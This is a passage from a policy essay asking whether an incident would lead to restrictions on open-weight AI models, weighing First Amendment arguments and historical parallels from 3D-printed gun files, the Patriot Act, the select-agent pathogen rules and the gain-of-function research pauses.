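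Paradis (2024) argues in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* that the algorithms that run a language model are instructions, which governments may regulate fairly freely, while the weights are data that encode a huge body of human writing. Developers choose that writing and decide how much each part counts. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that compiling other people's speech can itself be expressive, even when algorithms do the sorting. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer differently from one trained only on MSNBC transcripts, and Paradis interprets that difference as expressing the developers' point of view.

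Paradis answers the objection that nobody can read weights by saying that nobody can read the etchings on a CD either. The comparison is imperfect, because a CD player reproduces the recording, whereas a model generates text that its developers never saw and may disagree with. Paradis concedes that models abstract their material far more than ordinary compression does, but finds nothing in existing law that makes this difference decisive. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) also relies on a right to editorial control.

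Paradis is most persuasive about rules that target a model's opinions. If Congress banned models that praised the Chinese Communist Party, calling the weights mere machinery would not save the law. The argument is weaker against a rule covering only models able to break into computer networks, because a court could treat those models as the *Corley* court treated the DVD program. Paradis also notes that national security laws have sometimes survived strict scrutiny.

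The Third Circuit's test seems to favour Rozenshtein, but a model developer could make a much stronger case than Defense Distributed did, because researchers download weights to study how models represent ideas and publish modified versions to demonstrate findings. The government would reply with Kerr's point that almost any object can teach people about itself. It is hard to predict which side would win. The policy analyst Dean Ball dismissed reliance on "code is speech" as "copium" in a June 2026 post quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, and called for better test cases on whether creating, distributing and using AI is protected expression.

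Many leading open models are Chinese. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, so Moonshot AI, which is based in Beijing, could not challenge a ban on those grounds. Americans who wanted to download its models could try, because the Court has recognised a right to receive foreign publications since 1965. In January 2025, however, the Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the US market. The justices assumed that the First Amendment applied and accepted the government's concern about data collection. A ban on Chinese weights would involve a different concern, because people can run a model on their own computers without sending any data to its developer.

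Vagle argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (October 2026) that, because it is unclear whether weights are speech, any system that licenses them should include First Amendment protections. The usual safeguards come from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. The censor had to decide within a short fixed period, go to court to keep a film off the screen, and carry the burden of proof there. Officials also need clear standards, so that they cannot refuse a licence because they dislike the content.

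Mark and Scher expect a licensing scheme with suitable procedures to survive even if weights are protected speech. They see administrative law as a bigger obstacle because Congress would probably have to pass a new statute and agencies may write rules too slowly to keep up with AI. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) also concludes that recent Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. If so, an incident could still lead to restrictions, but officials who improvised under old statutes might well lose in court.

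Vagle's approach seems the most sensible of these, although its protections would have a drawback. If testers needed six months to find out whether a model could help someone make a virus, a short deadline would force the government to go to court with incomplete evidence.

### Did the restrictions work?

The gun files never became hard to find. Meyer (2018) reported in *Those Banned 3D-Printed Gun Files Are Now Available on Another Site* that they were back online two days after the Seattle order. Defense Distributed resumed online distribution in 2020 and, by its own count, has had millions of downloads. It now screens visitors and refuses people outside the United States and unlicensed people in New Jersey. The rules changed how a company with a known address did business, but any customer who passes the screening can repost the files.

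Other designers soon improved on the Liberator. In 2020 an anonymous designer in Germany released the FGC-9, a semi-automatic carbine that people can build without any commercially made gun parts, and fighters in Myanmar have since used it against the military government. Some countries restrict files for 3D-printed guns more tightly than the United States does. New South Wales in Australia made possessing them a crime in 2015, with a maximum sentence of 14 years.

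Police still recover few printed guns, though the number is rising. In 2025 Everytown, a gun-control group, gathered figures from about 20 US cities, where recoveries rose from just over 30 in 2020 to more than 300 in 2024. Those cities are not a national sample, and some of the rise may reflect officers learning what to look for. Many of the guns combine a printed frame with ordinary metal parts, and police departments may classify these differently. Nationally, police submitted about 1,600 privately made "ghost guns" for federal tracing in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021, but that category also includes guns assembled from kits.

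These figures cannot show whether the rules on files work. An American who wants a gun can usually buy or steal a better one than a home printer can make, so recoveries may be low simply because demand for printed guns is weak.

Regulators have had more success with gun parts than with files. A 2022 federal rule treated many ghost-gun kits as firearms, requiring serial numbers and background checks, and the Supreme Court upheld it in March 2025. After the rule, recoveries of ghost guns levelled off or fell in several large cities, including New York and Los Angeles. Other causes may have contributed, and buyers who can no longer get a kit may print a gun instead. But kit sellers were businesses that the government could find, which made kits easier to control than files.

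On December 4, 2024, a gunman killed Brian Thompson, the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, in Manhattan. Police arrested Luigi Mangione five days later and said he was carrying a partly 3D-printed pistol and a silencer. The killing drew attention to an existing campaign against 3D-printed guns. In 2023, a New York legislator had proposed background checks for buyers of 3D printers. In 2025, Manhattan's district attorney, Alvin Bragg, pressed printer companies to block gun files, and Thingiverse, a large library of printable designs, agreed to screen for them.

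New York then considered criminal penalties for sharing the files and a requirement that printers check each job against a database of gun parts, according to *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns*, an article from Syracuse University's law review. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Lawmakers want to restrict 3D printing to stop ghost guns*, describes similar "print blocker" proposals and opponents' worries about privacy. The killing supports the trigger claim only weakly. It gave momentum to state proposals, but most of them targeted printers, and no federal ban on publishing gun files seems to have followed.

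People disagree about whether print blockers would work. *Push to Make 3D Printers Unable to Make Gun Parts* (2026), from the gun-rights site Bearing Arms, cites a member of the Open Source Hardware Association who objects that small changes to a file can defeat matching against a database, and that most home printers lack the processing power to analyse shapes themselves. *An Adversarial Benchmark for Firearm Detection in 3D Printing*, a Columbia University project, maintains that good detection technology has long existed. However, its test covered only the small part that turns a semi-automatic pistol into a machine gun, which is much easier to define than every possible gun component. Even a good detector would not stop someone from replacing the printer's software.

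### Where gun files and weights differ

The gun-file cases have entered the AI debate mainly as legal precedent. Rozenshtein mentions them once, in a list of cases that followed *Bernstein*, and Paradis does not use them. Neither the Third Circuit's opinion nor Defense Distributed's petition discusses AI models. None of these legal texts helps answer the separate question of whether the failure to contain gun files predicts a similar failure for weights.

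A gun file has essentially one use, while a single model can write malware, translate a letter or help a hospital find flaws in its software. A broad restriction on weights would therefore block many more legitimate uses, and it would be harder to draft. New Jersey's law survived the vagueness challenge partly because it covers a narrow group of files that can do one thing. A ban on weights that "may be used" to write malicious code would cover nearly every capable model, so a workable law would have to set a threshold and specify how to measure it. Developers would argue over the tests, and users could push a model past the threshold after release by training it further.

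The largest models need much more expensive hardware than gun files do, since a printer good enough to make gun parts costs only a few hundred dollars. Hardware cost also separates these models from encryption software. Small models that run on a laptop are more like the Liberator files.

Another difference is that hobbyists designed better guns at home after the government acted against the first one, but they cannot train a new frontier model. Restrictions on new releases could therefore limit open weights more than the State Department's order limited printed guns, provided that China adopted the restrictions too.

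## The laws passed after 9/11 and the 2014 pause on virus research

Incidents led to restrictions in 2001 and 2014. After the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters that followed, Congress expanded the government's surveillance powers and limited who could handle dangerous microbes. In 2014, the Obama administration paused funding for some virus experiments after several laboratory accidents, though nobody had died in them.

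### Six weeks to the Patriot Act

The Bush administration sent Congress a draft bill eight days after the attacks. In early October the House Judiciary Committee approved a narrower version by 36 votes to 0, but House leaders replaced it overnight with a text closer to what the administration wanted. On October 15 a Senate aide opened a letter containing anthrax, and many congressional offices shut for testing. The House passed the final bill by 357 votes to 66 on October 24, the Senate passed it by 98 to 1 the next day, and President Bush signed it on October 26.

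Legal writers generally describe the passage of the USA PATRIOT Act as rushed, according to *The Making of the USA PATRIOT Act I*. In History News Network's *The Patriot Act Wasn't Given Real Scrutiny* (2005), a New York Law School professor complained that most House Democrats did not receive the text until shortly before the vote. The professor also recalled that many observers saw the bill as a collection of proposals that Congress had repeatedly rejected. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, for example, President Clinton sought broader powers for roving wiretaps, which follow a suspect from one phone to another. In 2000 his administration proposed applying the rules for tracing phone calls to email and web traffic.

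Officials who already wanted these powers therefore had drafts ready when the attacks made Congress receptive. Senator Gregg's call for access to encrypted messages failed in the same weeks, so having a proposal ready was not always enough to get it passed.

Sceptics in Congress won expiry dates for 16 surveillance provisions, which were due to lapse at the end of 2005. After two short extensions, Congress made 14 of them permanent in March 2006. The expiry dates should have prompted a review of how the powers had worked, but according to *The Patriot Act and the Surveillance Society*, the administration gave Congress almost none of the details needed to judge them. The other two provisions covered roving wiretaps in intelligence cases and, in Section 215, the FBI's power to demand business records. Congress kept renewing both until March 2020, when they lapsed because the House and Senate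 could not agree on terms.

Section 215 became the legal basis for the bulk collection of telephone records. The NSA began gathering the numbers, times and lengths of Americans' calls in October 2001, at first on the president's authority alone. A secret court approved the programme under Section 215 in 2006. After Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, examined the programme with access to classified material.

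In January 2014 the board found no case in which the programme had changed the outcome of an investigation into a threat to the United States or directly helped to discover an unknown plot, according to Intelligence Community News' *Privacy Board releases its 234-page report, with a dozen specific recommendations*. The closest case involved a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to a Somali militant group, and the board thought the FBI might have found him without the programme. Two of the five members dissented from the recommendation to end the programme, arguing that it was also useful for ruling out suspects and showing that a plot had no American connection. Congress ended bulk collection in 2015.

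The board's finding is a good reason to doubt officials' claims for emergency powers. It is weaker evidence about open-weight models, because the programme collected information about people rather than restricting their access to a dangerous technology.

### The anthrax letters and the pathogen rules

The anthrax letters of autumn 2001 killed five people and made 17 others ill. They led to rules restricting who may possess materials that both attackers and legitimate researchers want, which makes those rules a closer parallel to limits on model weights.

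A 1996 law already regulated transfers between laboratories of listed pathogens and toxins, known as select agents. The Patriot Act added rules on possession. It barred "restricted persons", including people with criminal records and visitors from designated countries, from working with these agents, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Module 1.0*. The Bioterrorism Preparedness Act of June 2002 also required laboratories to register and their staff to pass FBI checks.

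In 2010, Beatrice Dias and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University published a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* of how these laws had affected research. They compared papers on anthrax and the Ebola virus from before and after the laws, using *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium the laws didn't cover, as a control. They counted papers, authors and collaborations between institutions, and compared the number of papers with US research funding.

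Researchers published an average of 17 anthrax papers per $1 million of funding before 2002 and three afterwards, according to Elizabeth Casman, who led the analysis, in The Scientist's *Biosecurity laws hobble research*. The cost of a paper rose two- to five-fold for anthrax and Ebola, according to CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon researchers show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism*. Authors also left these fields faster than they left *Klebsiella* research. Yet the total number of papers rose, more new authors entered, and the collaboration networks grew. Collaboration with foreign scientists increased in Ebola research but decreased in anthrax research that did not involve live, virulent bacteria.

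The fall in papers per dollar probably exaggerates the burden of the rules. Graber notes in *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research* that the Bush administration increased funding for this research at the same time. A sudden rise in funding usually lowers the number of papers per dollar for a while, because laboratories must build facilities and hire people before they publish, and some of the money goes to work that never becomes a paper. Dias and colleagues did not measure whether the rules prevented attacks. Anthrax attacks were so rare before 2001 that their absence since then is weak evidence that the rules worked.

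The FBI concluded in 2010 that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at a US Army laboratory who had killed himself in 2008. A National Research Council panel later judged that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker was an American with authorised access, so the ban on certain foreigners would not have stopped him, though closer checks on staff might have. Congress had passed the possession rules before anyone knew who was responsible.

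### From the ferret experiments to the funding pause

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported altering H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual animal stand-in for humans in flu research. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, had paid for the work. A federal advisory board at first recommended publishing the papers without some details. In early 2012 it voted to publish both in full, according to Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work*.

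The Dutch government was stricter and required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending his manuscript to the journal *Science*. It granted the licence in April 2012. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeals court set that ruling aside two years later on procedural grounds. The case shows that a government can use export law to control the publication of a scientific paper, though the author here was a known scientist at a public institution who was willing to wait.

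Flu researchers had meanwhile announced a voluntary 60-day moratorium in January 2012, but it lasted a year while governments wrote new rules.

Critics of the research continued to press for restrictions. In a 2014 paper in *PLOS Medicine*, the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Alison Galvani used records of past infections among laboratory workers to estimate the risk. They assumed that a high-containment laboratory has a 0.2% chance of an infection each year. Ten laboratories working for ten years would then have about an 18% chance of at least one infection (1 − 0.998^100). An infected worker could start a pandemic. Some virologists replied that Lipsitch and Galvani had misread the infection data. Kawaoka argued that his findings had already shown the need for stocks of bird flu vaccine.

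Accidents that summer put the issue in the news. In June dozens of workers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may have been exposed to anthrax. On July 1 staff found six vials of smallpox virus in an unsecured storeroom on the NIH campus, and soon afterwards it emerged that the CDC had accidentally shipped a dangerous flu virus. None of the accidents involved a gain-of-function experiment. But Lipsitch and others met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that July, and hundreds of scientists signed their call for a full assessment of risks and benefits.

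On October 17, 2014, the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. It asked researchers with existing grants or private funding to pause voluntarily. Francis Collins, then the NIH director, later said that the measure halted 21 projects and that NIH exempted 10 of them over the next three years, five on influenza and five on MERS.

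The pause also affected less dangerous work. Undark interviewed Christopher Brooke, a virologist whose grant was held up for months over a flu strain Brooke considered low-risk, and Andrew Pekosz, who had to stop all laboratory work on seasonal flu. Seema Lakdawala, another flu researcher, cut back on work with dangerous pathogens. Police later confiscated weakened viruses from Lakdawala because the university had mistaken them for select agents.

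### From review to prohibition

NIH ended the pause in December 2017, after a long study of risks and benefits. A committee at the Department of Health and Human Services replaced the pause, reviewing risky proposals before NIH could fund them. The committee received only a handful of proposals in its first five years.

An anonymous scientist told Undark about applying in February 2022 to study mutations in a weakened form of the Covid-19 virus. NIH sent the proposal to the committee, which asked for documents but gave the team no template for them. The team submitted them in January 2024. That July, the committee rejected the project, partly because so much time had passed that the results might no longer be useful. A licensing system for AI models would amount to a ban if it had similar delays, because a model can go out of date within months.

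Covid-19 led to further restrictions, but slowly. In May 2024 the Biden administration widened the range of experiments that needed special review. University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) attributes the change to the pandemic and to concern about US-funded work on bat viruses in Wuhan, where the outbreak began. A year later President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and to replace the 2024 policy. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) counts 40 projects that stopped in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

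The *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (United States Government, 2026) replaced it in July 2026. The policy ends federal funding for experiments that could seriously harm society and that aim at, or are likely to produce, any of seven outcomes. These include making a pathogen more transmissible, helping it resist treatment and recreating an extinct one. An independent body must review proposals that might fall into this category. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from new life-science grants for up to five years.

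Lipsitch, who had long wanted stricter rules, said the possible results ranged "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the broad definitions would weaken the country's ability to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

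NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says that projects already on hold must wait for detailed rules. The rules were due in mid-November. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes with entries up to November 16, still described them as pending. By then, the suspension that began in May 2025 had lasted 18 months.

The July policy sets the strictest US rules yet on dangerous biology, but it exempts purely computational research, including software that designs new biological agents, unless the research involves a country or organisation on a list of concern. Officials chose not to restrict the AI models that might assist with dangerous biology. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported that the White House will instead set up a group to monitor AI in biology.

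### The limits of federal money

Every US restriction on gain-of-function research since 2014 has worked mainly through federal funding. The government knew who held the grants, and most academic virologists could not continue their research without them. The White House could therefore act in 2014 without a new law.

Funding conditions give the government much less control over researchers who do not need federal money. In 2022 Boston University researchers made a hybrid of two coronavirus strains without first clearing the experiment with NIH, and the university said it had not needed clearance because it had paid for the work itself. The July 2026 policy requires institutions with federal life-science grants to report risky work that others fund, but only encourages those without such grants to follow similar rules. It states that stopping all such research in the United States would take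 a new law. US funding conditions also do not bind foreign laboratories that have no US federal funding.

Few developers of open-weight models depend on grants. One exception is the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, to which the National Science Foundation committed $75 million in 2025 for open models. The federal government has more influence over large companies that sell to it, but a threat to withdraw federal money would have no effect on the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

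The people who download models are even harder to reach. In 2014 NIH could contact the leaders of 21 projects, whereas popular open models have many thousands of unregistered users. A funding pause also stops an experiment before the dangerous virus exists, and the equivalent for AI is to stop a developer before it releases the weights.

The supply of DNA is another chokepoint in biology. A person who used an open-weight model to design a virus would still need DNA, which many laboratories order from commercial suppliers. Starting in July 2027, NIH will require the researchers it funds to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that comply with a national screening policy, according to Harvard Medical School. Screening can catch a dangerous order whichever model the customer used. But NIH's requirement again covers only federally funded buyers, and it does not address cyberattacks.

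### Would an AI incident bring overreaction or inaction?

Commentators draw opposite lessons from this history. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, warn of overreaction. They argue that the government cannot count an open model's safeguards when it decides whether a release is safe, because users can remove them. They also argue that if officials have no tests or standards ready when a dangerous open model appears, security agencies will easily persuade political leaders that a clampdown is the only choice. They can easily imagine a ban on American open models, or on running open models on American servers. To prevent this, they propose that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre develop evaluations for open models now.

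Leicht's evidence in *Locked Down* is the government's erratic treatment of Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026, not September 11. Leicht does mention the Patriot Act as an example of a law that Congress passed hastily and that gave the executive too much power. Leicht expects restrictions to begin as severe overreach, soften after protests and then partly remain. The essay is mostly about advanced AI in general, though Leicht treats open models as the first place where the conflict is visible.

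The Patriot Act fits that pattern fairly well, since most of its temporary powers became permanent. Gain-of-function research also ended up under tighter control, but less directly, because NIH allowed it again for more than seven years between the 2014 pause and the 2025 suspension.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies catastrophic risks from AI, argued the opposite in the 2022 post *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*. Covid-19 killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, yet governments did not ban gain-of-function research. Soares thought a ban should have been far easier than restricting AI, because the research is often publicly funded and has little commercial value. He concluded that if a pandemic did not lead governments to ban it, an AI disaster probably would not make them act sensibly either. However, he was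 writing about AI in general and about international coordination to prevent catastrophe, which is much harder to achieve than a US restriction on open weights.

Later events have weakened the argument. The US government suspended funding in 2025 and announced a prohibition in 2026, though the suspension came more than five years after the pandemic began, and Congress has still not banned the research. Soares was right that a disaster would not bring quick or worldwide action. If the post also meant that a disaster would have little effect on US policy, that part was wrong.

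Some commentators now use the same history to argue for moderate regulation of AI. Joe Borelli, a former New York City politician, compares AI developers' accidents to laboratory leaks and calls for mandatory incident reports in the Washington Examiner article *On AI, let's not replicate the gain-of-function failures* (2026). He rejects an outright halt and does not discuss open weights.

Congress acted faster in 2001 than after Covid-19 partly because the cause was clearer. The government blamed al-Qaeda within days of September 11, and the Justice Department already had a list of powers it wanted. Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about whether Covid-19 came from an animal or a laboratory, and the question became partisan. A ban on gain-of-function research was an obvious response only to people who suspected a laboratory. The scale of the harm cannot explain the difference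 in speed, because the 2014 pause came within months of accidents that killed nobody. Nobody disputed the cause of those accidents, and the White House already controlled the research funding.

An AI-assisted attack could resemble either case. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer leaves no records with a developer, so unless investigators seized the machine, they might not learn which model was used or whether it made much difference. Supporters and opponents of open models could then argue about the cause for years. If investigators quickly traced a deadly attack to a Chinese model, the politics would be closer to those of 2001. Congress could easily rush through the pending bans on federal use of Chinese models, which would not make the models any harder for an attacker to get.
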